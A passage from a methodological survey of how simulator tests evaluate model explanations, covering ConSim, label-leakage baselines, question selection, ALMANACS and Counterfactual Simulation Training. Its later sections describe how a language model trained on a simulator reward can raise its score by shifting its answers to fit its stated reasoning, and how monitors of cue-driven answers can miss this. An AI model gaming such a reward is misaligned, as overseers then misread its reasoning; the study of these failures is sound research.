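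Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped the simulator, and penalized leakage. They left the models' answers out of this part of the training objective, so a model could not improve its score on that part by giving the answers the simulator expected.

### ConSim and its hidden class names

*ConSim* tests explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's internal activity. Researchers usually describe a concept with the words that activate it most strongly. In a model that sorts biographies by occupation, one concept might be described by "teeth" and "dentistry".

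The test has three phases. In the initial phase, the simulator gets a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class. In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the model's outputs for 20 new texts and sees no explanations for them. The baselines use matching prompts without explanations.

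With ordinary class names, explanations made no significant difference to GPT-4o-mini, the main simulator. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. To prevent this, they also ran every test with anonymous classes ("Surgeon" became "Class_0"), so the simulator had to work out what each class meant from the examples and explanations. Explanations clearly helped in these tests.

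The ranking of the concept methods was similar with GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular simulator, but all three might share a way of solving the problem that people don't use. *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

### High scores without any information about the model

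Poché also led the 2026 critique of this approach. Poché and colleagues first reproduced the broad ranking from 2025, then extended the test to six datasets, four smaller simulators and two more kinds of explanation: attributions, and rationales that justify an output in ordinary sentences.

As mentioned earlier, simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they reproduced more than 40 per cent of the model's errors. That minimum assumes that they also reproduced all of its correct outputs. If a simulator reproduces a share r of the correct outputs and a share w of the errors, its score on these balanced items is

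(r + w) ÷ 2.

If r is only 0.9, a score above 0.7 requires w to be more than 0.5.

A simulator that knew nothing about the model could still reproduce its errors, probably because many of these "errors" are reasonable readings of ambiguous texts. Poché and colleagues chose some groups of classes, such as dentist, physician and surgeon, because the model often confused them. A surgeon's biography that mostly describes general medical work might lead both the model and the simulator to answer "physician". Dataset labels can also be debatable. When three of the researchers behind LAS answered their own test questions, they agreed with the official labels only 70 to 72 per cent of the time.

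Explanations added little to these scores. With three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally raised the score by one to three points. Attributions gave a significant gain with only one simulator, and rationales did not give a significant gain with any. With the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the average score, and four of the five differences were significant.

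Simulators also made the same prediction on 77 to 90 per cent of items under any two prompt types, even when one contained only class names. On film reviews from IMDB, simulators given only the class names gave the true label more than 90 per cent of the time. They matched the model on only about half the items, so they were clearly judging the reviews rather than predicting the model's answers.

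The content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter either. For the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's leading concept for dentists included words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another method used "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

As a remedy, Poché and colleagues instructed the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output even where the simulator would disagree, but scores generally fell.

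These results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have added little to what the examples had already shown. The clearest gains came on short texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse without help. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of the same explanations.

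### An explanation that only names the class

Anonymous class labels were meant to stop the simulator from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can make this ineffective without containing any information about the model. In their baseline, the concept given for each class is the class's real name. Once the simulator learns that Class_0 means "surgeon", it can again classify the biographies directly.

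This baseline scored 0.022 higher than the best of the six real methods and 0.138 higher than no explanation. With ordinary class names, where there was nothing to decode, its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002.

By subtraction, the best real method beat no explanation by about 0.116 when the classes were anonymous. Naming the classes gives a larger gain, and concepts such as "teeth" and "dentistry" also reveal which class is the dentists, so most of the 0.116 could come from this clue. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fix this, because synonyms and related words give the same clue. Without the baseline, the 0.116 would look like strong evidence that the method's concepts help a simulator predict the model.

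### When a model moves towards the simulator's answers

These experiments kept the model fixed. If the model changes too, simulation accuracy can also rise because the simulator is solving the task itself.

Suppose a language model predicts the bank's lending decisions by making its own judgment of each application. It is right on 70 of 100 applications, the original program is right on 84, and both are wrong on 4. By the earlier formula, they disagree on 16 + 30 − 2 × 4 = 38 applications, so simulation accuracy is 62 per cent.

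The bank then retrains the program. Its task accuracy is still 84 per cent, but 14 of its 16 errors now fall on applications that the simulator also gets wrong. Disagreement drops to 16 + 30 − 2 × 14 = 18, and simulation accuracy rises to 82 per cent. The simulator gives the same answers as before, so simulation accuracy has risen without anyone learning anything about the program.

People might not find the modified program easier to predict. A clerk who makes mistakes on different applications than the simulator does could even find it harder. The 20-point gain therefore shows only that the program is closer to this simulator, not that it is simpler in general.

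Some baselines would expose the change, if researchers ran them on both the original and the modified program:

| Baseline | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No information: task description and class names only | Outputs that have moved towards the simulator's own answers | Outputs that have become more regular in a way the simulator can learn only from examples |
| Examples only: the model's outputs on other inputs, without explanations | Both kinds of change | Explanations that help by leaking the answer |
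| Label leakage: an explanation that only names the class | Gains that come from decoding hidden class names | Any change in the model |
| Always giving the true answer | A model that has become more accurate | Errors that the model and the simulator now share |

In the lending example, the no-information score would rise from 62 to 82, and this rise would account for the whole gain. Always giving the true answer would score 84 both times. Balancing the items by whether the model is right would not remove the problem either, because the two now agree on more of the model's errors.

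Subtracting a no-explanation baseline on the same model avoids crediting the explanation with the effect of the change to the model, but it can make the explanation seem to have become less useful. Suppose an explanation corrects half of the simulator's wrong predictions. It adds 19 points on the original model but only 9 on the modified one, because the simulator makes fewer wrong predictions there without the explanation. Researchers should report the baseline scores as well as the gains.

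### Explanations that help with the question

Even when the model stays the same, an explanation may help the simulator do the task rather than understand the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which compares attributions and rationales, shows how researchers can check for this. Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of reading questions, each pair about the same passage. Three language models answered both questions in each pair. Given a model's answer to the first question, GPT-5-mini predicted that model's answer to the second, once with an explanation of the first answer and once without.

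These are the gains in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attributions reworded by another language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
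| The most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek-R1, a second simulator tested on the Llama explanations, also gained most from the step-by-step reasoning and much less from the reworded attributions, so more fluent wording alone does not explain the larger gain.

Hong and Roth tested whether reasoning improves a simulator's predictions because it reveals how each model works. They gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Most of the benefit came from information that was useful for predicting any of the models. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the simulator was predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. Those two models' own reasoning raised it by an average of 20.3 points, only about 2 points more than Llama's reasoning did.

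One of their examples illustrates such information. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the simulator first predicted a date. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the simulator then switched to "no answer", the model's actual response. A careful reader of the passage could have made the same prediction without knowing anything about the model.

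Swapping explanations between models is therefore a useful addition to the two-phase test. The difference between the simulator's scores with a model's own explanation and with another model's is a better estimate of what the simulator learned about that model, although it also depends on how well each model explains itself. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports no tests with people, so it does not show how closely its scores match human understanding.

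### Agreement with people, and the case for a cheap screen

Few studies directly compare these models with people. To check LAS, three of the researchers acted as the simulator on 600 items, giving 1,800 responses. In 78 per cent of cases, they and T5 agreed on whether an explanation leaked. They agreed less on whether it helped. The explanation corrected T5's prediction on 159 items, but it corrected the human simulator's prediction on only 50 of those. Often the person could already predict the output from the input alone. The correlation between the two sets of item scores was 0.29.

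These experts knew the project well but, unlike T5, had no training on the model's outputs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary users would do after studying a model. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations were most closely related to whether the explanation leaked the answer, and they did not favour the explanations that helped T5 most.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found better agreement between simulated and human results by comparing whole explanation methods instead of single items. (This Chen is not Zhong's co-author on the eagles and penguins study.) They trained a separate small model, called an agent, for each kind of information that participants might see, then compared the agents' accuracy with that of people, with 20 people in each group. One task was to judge whether a model's output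 would rise if a certain feature increased, and the other was to judge whether the model's training data contained a particular fault. SHAP, like LIME, gives each feature a weight, but calculates it differently.

| Task | Explanation | Agents (% correct) | People (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Fault in the training data | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
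| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | Model outputs only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The best method differed between the tasks, and the agents identified it both times. Their results were less reliable for small differences. In the first task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though the difference for people was not significant. The agents were far more accurate than people throughout, so their accuracy can't be used to predict people's.

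A third comparison used the results of Hase and Bansal. Agents and people both scored highest with LIME, followed by Anchor and then no explanation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the agents saw an explanation of the item they were predicting, which may have leaked the answer. Hase and Bansal had kept such explanations out of their forward test. The human scores also combined forward and counterfactual tests.

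Chen, Johnson and colleagues propose using agents to choose what to test on people, not to replace the user study. For example, a team testing ten explanation methods on 20 people each, plus a control group of 20, would need 220 people. If agents narrowed the list to two methods, the team would need only 60, or it could keep all 220 and have more than 70 in each group, which would make a small gain easier to detect.

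Tests with agents are more useful for ruling out explanation methods than for approving them. If an agent with plenty of training data gets nothing from an explanation, the explanation probably contains little usable information, though people may have background knowledge that the agent lacks. If the explanation helps the agent, people may still fail to use the information in it, as may have happened with the attention highlights in the experiments by Pruthi and colleagues.

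The same tests can check a modified model before anyone recruits users. If a simulator with no information predicts the modified model much better than the original, part of any later gain may not come from the explanation. If it doesn't, the modified model may still be easier for people to predict, since that can happen without the model moving closer to a particular simulator's answers. Untrained people would therefore still have to predict both models.

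## 2023–2026: test questions chosen so that guessing fails

Suppose a clerk knows nothing about the bank's lending program and assumes it makes the same decisions she would. If her decisions match the program's on 85 of 100 randomly drawn applications, she predicts its output correctly 85 times. A colleague who has studied the program for a month can do better only on the other 15. If he gets five of those right and makes no new mistakes, he scores 90, and a study would need about 680 answers from each kind of clerk to detect the difference reliably.

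With randomly chosen questions, everyone therefore scores high, and users who understand the model can score only slightly higher than those who don't. Scores also rise if the model's answers simply become more like people's own.

Balancing the items by whether the model is right, as Hase and Bansal did, doesn't rule out guessing that the model will answer as you would, because someone who makes the same mistakes as the model can still score well that way. To rule out this kind of guessing, researchers have to compare the model's outputs with the answers the people or simulators would give themselves.

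### Questions written from the explanation

In 2023, Chen and colleagues guarded against leakage by asking about inputs other than the explained one, and had language models write them.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions and explained their answers, either by reasoning before the answer or by justifying it afterwards. The first task consisted of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, like the one about finding a BLT in Casablanca. In the second, the models chose the better of two replies to a post. For each explanation, the same two models then wrote new questions that a reader should be able to answer from it, ten in the first task and six in the second.

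Three crowdworkers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each new yes-or-no question, using common knowledge where the explanation left something out. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say yes when asked whether pigs can. The researchers dropped questions for which the explanation implied no answer, and kept about 59 per cent of the questions in the first task and 79 per cent in the second. The crowdworkers sometimes disagreed, as they did about whether an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans implied anything about turtles and sharks.

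The surviving questions give two scores for each explanation:

precision = (surviving questions on which the inferred answer matches the model's) ÷ (surviving questions),

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two surviving questions).

If four of ten questions drop out and five of the other six match, precision is 83 per cent. Generality is low if the surviving questions are all nearly the same. Precision is simulation accuracy on the questions that the explanation covers, and these are the average results in per cent:

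| Task | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, justified afterwards | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, justified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the better reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Chen and colleagues considered these scores low for questions with only two possible answers. People also couldn't recognise a precise explanation by how convincing it looked. Their plausibility ratings had a correlation of only 0.012 with precision, although the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.388.

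As a check, the researchers made a model justify answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so the predictions depended on what the explanations said. But this doesn't show how much an ordinary explanation adds, because a sensible one usually implies the answer a person would have given anyway, and the study had no baseline without explanations.

The comparison between models has the same weakness. GPT-4 may have had higher precision because its explanations were better, or because its answers more often match what people expect. The two models were also tested on different questions, since the questions came from each model's own explanations. In the second task, GPT-4 replaced the crowdworkers as simulator, because it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. When GPT-4 predicted its own choices, the rule "the model answers as I would" should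 have worked unusually well.

### Small changes to the question

Hong and Roth added the missing baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) and compared several ways of writing the test questions. Their 28 student volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up. They later saw the same items again with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Each of the 50 starting questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of the seven freely, and the other four each changed one aspect of the starting question.

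| Follow-up | Example | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | – | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | – | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | – | 58 | 58 |
| Changed assumption | If Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins, could they replace the pins? | 36 | 40 |
| Added context | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76 | 82 |
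| Replaced word | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? (originally "a car") | 76 | 80 |
| Changed quantity | Do some birds fly? (originally "all birds") | 82 | 84 |
| Overall | – | 61.4 | 63.4 |

The overall gain was 2 points. With 100 answers per row in each round, the margin of error would be about 5 points even if the answers were independent. The explanation always came second, so practice may have contributed to the gain. Participants' confidence nevertheless rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

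People's accuracy depended far more on the type of follow-up question than on the explanation. In the full dataset, the models changed their answer on 35 to 40 per cent of follow-ups with added context, a replaced word or a changed quantity, and on 50 to 53 per cent of the other types. Guessing that the model will repeat its first answer therefore works better for those three types, and participants' comments show that many used this rule when a follow-up closely resembled the original question. A study with only those three types would have reported that people correctly predict GPT-4's answers about 80 per cent of the time.

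Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. The weaker judge gained about 30 points and the stronger about 15, much more than the people did. Unlike the people, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. When the weaker judge predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups GPT-4 had written, step-by-step explanations raised its score from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent. But they also raised the share of items on which it guessed from 56.6 to 91.4 per cent. Its accuracy on the items it guessed rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent.

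If the judge had tossed a coin each time it declined to answer, its score would have risen from about 69 to 85 per cent, a gain half as large. Even this may overstate how much the explanations helped, because the judge might have done better than a coin if Hong and Roth had made it answer. The judges' predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, so their gains are weak evidence of what people would learn.

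### Scenarios with unfamiliar details

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) uses test scenarios that differ from the training scenarios to prevent a simulator from succeeding by finding a similar case and copying the answer.

Their benchmark covers 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring, with 15 templates for each. A template is a short scenario with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap. In one, a doctor at a small hospital can save either a group, such as convicted criminals who need organ transplants, or a single person, such as a famous pianist with injured hands. The test questions include phrases that never appear in the training questions. A simple statistical model that predicted the answers from the wording did worse on these questions than on new questions made only from phrases used in training.

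Mills and colleagues avoided questions with a correct answer, so that knowing the subject would not be enough to predict a model's answers. They also discarded templates on which a model gave almost the same answer every time, a rule that would remove every template for a program that always answers yes.

The simulator, GPT-4, received the ten training questions most similar to each test question, along with the model's answers, and estimated the probability that the model would answer yes to the test question. No kind of explanation reliably improved these estimates. For one of the two models in the study, the average error was 0.15 without explanations and 0.14 with each of the four kinds. For the other, it was 0.12 without explanations and 0.12 or 0.13 with them.

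Mills and colleagues used an artificial model whose rule they knew to test whether the simulator could use explanations at all, since such a result could mean that it can't. When they gave GPT-4 the rule's weights, its error fell from 0.54 to 0.16 on another measure, where a perfect prediction scores 0. Even a vague description of the rule reduced the error to 0.30. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation in these scenarios, at least for a simple model.

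Ten people also spent 40 hours each predicting answers to a sample of the questions. Explanations made no clear difference to their predictions overall either, but two kinds helped them on the hiring questions, where explanations did not help GPT-4. The unfamiliar phrases make copying from similar cases less useful, but a simulator can still assume that the model reasons the way the simulator does.

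### Choosing items on which a particular guess fails

Researchers can rule out a particular way of guessing by keeping only the test questions on which it leads to the wrong prediction. Three selection rules each exclude a different false explanation for a good score.

| Keep items where | False explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| The user's own answer differs from the model's output | The user assumed that the model answers as they would |
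| A surrogate's output differs from the original model's | The user learned the surrogate, not the original model |
| The simulator's own answer differs from the model's output | The language model acting as simulator answered the question itself |

To apply the user rule, researchers ask people for their own answers before telling them anything about the model. The rule doesn't exclude every gain from knowing the subject better. The user got some of the selected items wrong and the model got them right, so an explanation that teaches the subject can still raise the score. Selecting only items that the user got right and the model got wrong would prevent this.

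The surrogate rule suits people who have studied a simple imitation of the model, such as clerks who learned a small decision tree in place of the lending program. Vision researchers had already used this kind of item to compare two models of how people recognise objects. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes showing people images that the two models classify differently, so that at least one model must be wrong about each person's answer. The method needs no true labels because it uses only the disagreement between the models. In the lending case, the method compares two accounts of what a clerk has learned, and because there are only two possible outputs, every answer fits exactly one of them.

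Mills and colleagues used a less strict version of the surrogate rule. GPT-4 wrote several hundred templates for each topic, and the researchers kept the 15 on which their simple statistical model predicted worst. This selection makes it harder to score well with a simple rule about the wording, but it doesn't guarantee that such a rule fails on any particular question.

Hase and Potts applied the simulator rule by rejection sampling, which means producing many candidates and discarding those that fail a condition. A language model wrote variations on each question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Hase and Potts kept variations that the model being studied and the simulator answered differently, so that the simulator would have to rely on the studied model's written reasoning.

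The simulator could not predict these answers by giving its own, but it could still guess from the model's answer to the original question, which can be a strong clue. If the model says "yes" to a question about the most of something, "no" is a sensible prediction for the reversed version. On two datasets, before any training, a simulator that saw the reasoning was only 1.5 points more accurate than one that saw just the original answer. Tests built from questions on which the simulator and the model disagree therefore still need a no-explanation baseline.

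### The user who always answers the opposite

In the earlier example, the clerk's rule agrees with the program on 85 of 100 random applications. If researchers test her only on applications where the rule and the program disagree, the rule scores 0% instead of 85%. They would have to look through about 670 random applications to find 100 such cases.

Suppose she works out how they chose the items, or notices that she is always wrong. She can then predict the opposite of what she would do herself. With only two possible outputs, she scores 100 without knowing anything about the program. This works less well with three or more outputs, because after ruling out one answer she still has to choose among the others.

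In Hong and Roth's study, people who saw no explanations correctly predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups with a changed assumption 36 per cent of the time, well below chance. Reversing all of those predictions would have given 64 per cent accuracy, higher than people's average over all the follow-ups.

The remedy is to include items on which the user and the model agree. Let a be the share of these that the user predicts correctly, and d the share of the disagreement items. On an even mix,

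score = 100 × (a + d) ÷ 2.

Suppose a user departs from their own answer on a share q of the items, without knowing which ones call for it. Then a = 1 − q and d = q, so the expected score is 50 whatever q is. A clerk who always gives her own answer, always gives the opposite or tosses a coin scores 50. Telling users that half the items are disagreement items doesn't help, because to do better they need to know where the program departs from their own judgement.

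Other proportions don't have this property. If 80 per cent of the items are disagreement items, always giving the opposite answer scores 80 per cent. Researchers should also report a and d separately, because an explanation that only persuades people that the model is unlike them will raise d and lower a by the same amount.

### How selection can look like learning

People don't always answer the same question in the same way. Suppose a clerk's considered judgement matches the program on 80 of 100 applications and differs on 20, but one time in ten she slips and gives the opposite answer. Researchers will then find about 26 disagreements, of which 18 are real and 8 are slips. If she judges those 26 applications again, having learned nothing, about 9 of her answers will match the program, and her score will rise from 0 to 35 per cent.

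This is regression to the mean, and in a before-and-after study it would look like an effect of the explanation. Researchers can avoid it by selecting the items with one group of people and testing another. The new group may also score 35 per cent at first, but its score should not change after an explanation that teaches nothing. The two groups need similar backgrounds, because applications that mislead clerks may not mislead branch managers. If the items have to be chosen for each person, that person can answer them twice before seeing an explanation, once for the selection and once for the baseline.

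Selecting questions this way can also make a modified model seem easier to predict than the original when it isn't. For example, the original and modified programs might each agree with the clerk on 85 of 100 random applications, so neither is easier for her to predict. Each disagrees with her on 15, including 5 applications where both do. If researchers test her only on the 15 where she disagrees with the original, and she predicts that each program will answer as she does, she would score 0 on the original and 10 out of 15, or 67 per cent, on the modified program.

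Applying the same rule to both programs removes this advantage, but the researchers must also decide whether to use separate sets of items. If each program has its own 15 applications, she scores 0 on both. That is fair here, but she would also score 0 on both if the modified program disagreed with her on only 5 of 100 random applications, so separate sets would hide a real simplification. Pooling the two sets and testing her on all the items for both programs would reveal it. In the first case, the pool has 25 applications, and she gets 10 right for each program. In the second, if the modified program's 5 disagreements are also disagreements with the original, the pool has 15 applications, and she scores 0 on the original program and 67 per cent on the modified one.

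Researchers who use separate sets should therefore report how many candidates each model required. If it takes 670 random applications to find 100 disagreements between the clerk and the original program, and 2,000 to find 100 with the modified program, the modified program agrees with the clerk more often. Mills and colleagues chose templates separately for each model, which suits a comparison of explanations for one model but would be a poor way to find out whether one model is easier to predict than the other.

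The same bias could partly explain why Hase and Potts's training improved predictions on two datasets even for a simulator that saw no reasoning. The procedure they describe generates the questions once and repeats only the later steps in each round of training. They had chosen questions on which the simulator predicted the model's answers poorly, so almost any training that changed those answers could have made them easier to predict. On the other two datasets this simulator improved little, if at all, so the effect may not be large. Testing a model given the same amount of unrelated training would show how much of the improvement came from the choice of questions.

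### Items that rarely occur

Questions chosen this way can be unlike anything a user will meet. One scenario in *ALMANACS* involves a door in the basement that leads to a world of talking animals. Hase and Potts acknowledge that their questions aren't tied to any particular danger. Chen and colleagues recommend that a model's users and developers decide which kinds of altered input they care about.

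Unusual items can still be worth testing, as the apartments with too many bathrooms were, because they can expose mistakes that ordinary items don't. But disagreement items don't have to be unusual. *Controversial stimuli* notes that if two models differ mainly on ordinary images, a suitable search for disagreements will lead towards ordinary images. A bank could search its past applications for disagreements before inventing new applications.

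As with Hase and Bansal's balanced items, a gain on selected items may be worth little in daily work. Suppose a bank clerk is tested on predicting a program's decisions, and she and the program agree on half the test applications. Before training, she assumes the program always agrees with her, so she scores 50 per cent on the test and 85 per cent on ordinary applications, where they agree 85 per cent of the time. After training, she correctly predicts 95 per cent of the agreements and 40 per cent of the disagreements. Her test score rises to 67.5 per cent, but her score on ordinary applications rises only to about 87 per cent. Whether those two extra correct predictions per 100 justify the training depends on how much the bank loses when she gets such applications wrong.

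## 2026: models trained so that others can predict them

So far, researchers have mostly used simulation accuracy as a score at the end of a study. They can also use it as a reward during training, so that a language model learns to do whatever helps a simulator predict it. Lage and colleagues came close to this when they selected decision trees by how quickly people could read them, but they were choosing among finished trees, whereas a training reward changes the model itself.

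Suppose the bank's lending program is now a language model that writes out its reasoning before each decision. It refuses an applicant and gives her debts as the reason. A simulator reads this and predicts that the program would approve her if she had no debts. In fact the program would still refuse her because of her short employment record. The prediction is wrong, so the program earns no reward. Two changes would earn the reward next time. The program could mention her employment record, which would tell people something about how it decides. Or it could start approving applicants like her who have no debts, which would make the old explanation true by changing the program.

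In symbols, the reward is 1 if

g(x, r, y, x′) = y′,

and 0 otherwise. Here g is the simulator, x the original question, r the model's reasoning, y its answer, x′ the altered question and y′ the model's answer to that. Both r and y′ come from the model in training, so it can make the two sides match by changing either one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues closed off the second route in 2020 by leaving the model's answers out of that part of the training objective. Later methods have not always done so.

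### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts introduced Counterfactual Simulation Training in February 2026. They wanted to improve the reasoning that language models write before answering, which can look sensible and still leave out what decided the answer. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers create pairs of questions. In one version, they insert a cue into a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the altered question is the same one without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, and the researchers keep it only if the model and the simulator answer it differently.
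2. The model answers both questions and writes out its reasoning. For related questions, it makes 16 attempts at the original.
3. The simulator, another language model, sees the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question.
4. If no attempt leads to a correct prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning. It sees the answers to both questions, must keep the original answer, and gets up to ten tries.
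5. The model trains on the successful and failed reasoning. The process then returns to the second step, for up to six rounds.

For a question x, training minimises

−w log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 w log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε),

where p is the probability that the model writes a given text, r⁺ and y⁺ are successful reasoning and the answer after it, and r⁻ and y⁻ are the failed versions. The first term shrinks as the successful text becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as the failed text becomes less likely. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The weight w is 5 when the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one.

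This loss applies to the answers as well as the reasoning. If the model's 16 attempts end in different answers, the simulator may succeed more often after one answer than after the other, and training then favours that answer. This is one way the answers could have shifted, though Hase and Potts did not trace how they did.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a physics question asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the question wrongly marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model simply states that this answer is correct. After training, it works out that the pull would double, but writes that the comment contradicts this and that it will follow the comment. A simulator can now predict that the model would answer "twice as much" if the comment were removed. Hase and Potts accept that the model still follows the comment,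 because their aim is for it to disclose that it does so.

The rewriting instructions specify almost exactly this pattern: first argue for the answer the model gives without the cue, then say that the cue changed the answer. During testing, the model has to do this without having seen its answer to the question without the cue, so a correct statement contains real information about the model, but only about one cue in one question.

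### A simulator that never sees the reasoning

To find out whether the reasoning or the answers had changed, Hase and Potts ran the simulator a second time without the reasoning. This control sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. If its accuracy rises during training, the answers themselves have become easier to predict. Call the reasoning's added value the simulator's accuracy with the reasoning minus its accuracy without it. Then

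total gain = gain of the control + growth in the reasoning's added value.

The main experiments trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on four sets of two-option questions. SNLI questions are about whether one sentence follows from another, ETHICS-commonsense questions call for moral judgements, ETHICS-justice questions are about whether a stated reason justifies a decision, and MMLU-Pro-Law questions are about law.

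With cues, Hase and Potts replaced accuracy with a monitoring score, because a simulator that always predicts "the cue made no difference" is usually right. The score is

√(share of cue-driven answers the simulator catches × share of other answers it correctly leaves alone).

It rose by 31 to 48 points across the four datasets, while the control's score stayed about the same. On SNLI, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator caught went from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. (By the formula, that is a rise of about 57 points, so these figures and the range of 31 to 48 probably describe different runs.)

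The model had not learned to disclose every influence, though. When Hase and Potts trained a larger model, Qwen3-235B, on cues that argue against an answer, its score rose only from 53 to 57, whereas it rose from 34 to 72 for cues that favour one. They also put the cue in the altered question, so that the model had to describe in advance how it would react. The model had no information about which cue would appear and often discussed the wrong one.

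The gains were much smaller when related questions replaced the cues. The reasoning's added value rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on ETHICS-justice. Each test had 2,000 questions, so the reasoning led to a net 30 extra correct predictions on each before training, and 48 on SNLI and 60 on ETHICS-justice afterwards. Hase and Potts report that the added value at the end of training is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but that comparison does not test their claim that training increased it.

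On ETHICS-commonsense and MMLU-Pro-Law, the control improved along with the simulator that saw the reasoning, so the gain came from changes in the model's answers. Some of the gain on SNLI probably did too. Hase and Potts report that simulation accuracy rose by about 2 points there, but the reasoning's added value grew by only 0.9, so the control improved by about 1.1 points. On a fifth dataset, the general-knowledge test MMLU, both simulators got slightly worse.

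Without the control, all four gains would have looked like better reasoning. Comparing task accuracy might not have corrected this impression, since training typically changed accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. However, the accuracy results that Hase and Potts cite come from the MMLU cue experiment, where they measured accuracy on the uncued versions of the questions. These results do not show how accuracy changed on the moral and legal questions where the answers became easier to predict.

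### What a flat control can miss

The monitoring score is designed not to depend on how often cues change the model's answer, so it can miss simplification that comes from resisting cues. The training cues originally changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to 35 per cent of MMLU questions. A simulator that always predicts "no difference" would be right on 65 of 100 such questions. If training made the model resist cues, so that they changed only 10 answers, the same simulator would be right on 90. The model would be far easier to predict, but the simulator's monitoring score would be 0 in both cases because it would identify none of the cue-driven answers.

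Researchers therefore also need to report how often cues change the answer. Hase and Potts reported this rate on MMLU, and it stayed roughly constant in their larger models. They chose the weight of 5 partly to keep it constant. The control usually fails only when a cue has changed the answer, so weighting those cases heavily rewards the model for following cues as well as for reporting that it did. The model could follow cues more often with a higher weight and less often with a lower one.

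A second problem applies to any score. Suppose the lending program refuses 100 applicants, giving debts as the reason for 50 and employment for the other 50, but these reasons are unrelated to its decisions. If every applicant cleared their debts, it would approve half of each group. A simulator that uses the stated reasons to predict who would then be approved is right half the time, and so is a control that guesses. Training then changes the decisions so that clearing debts leads to approval for exactly those applicants whose refusals were attributed to debts. The simulator is now right every time, while the control is still right only half the time, provided it can't infer from an application which reason the program will give.

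The reasoning's added value has risen from 0 to 50 points, even though the reasoning itself is unchanged. If the control stays flat, the answers did not become easier to predict on their own, but they may have changed to fit the reasoning. To detect that, researchers have to put the altered questions to both the original and the trained model and compare the answers. In the cue experiments, better reasoning is still the more likely cause, because the rewriting taught the model to mention cues and the published examples show it doing so.

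The control also cannot show that people would benefit, because every simulator in Hase and Potts's experiments was a language model. Adding more language models may not help much, because they can predict in similar ways. Poché and colleagues found that three simulators from different companies made the same prediction about 85 per cent of the time.

### Keeping the answers where they were

Hase and Potts tried to keep the model's answers stable by adding some altered questions to the training data, with the model's own answers. They added 80 per cent of these questions in the cue experiments and 20 per cent in the others. The answers shifted mainly in the other experiments, perhaps because of the lower share. This is a conjecture, because the two groups of experiments also differed in the kind of question, the number of attempts (1 or 16) and the number of passes over the data in each training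 round (5 or 20). Hase and Potts describe no experiment that varies only the share.

Even with a higher share, small shifts in the model's behaviour could add up over six rounds. The model answers the questions again in each round, so the added answers keep it close to its behaviour in the latest round rather than to that of the original model.

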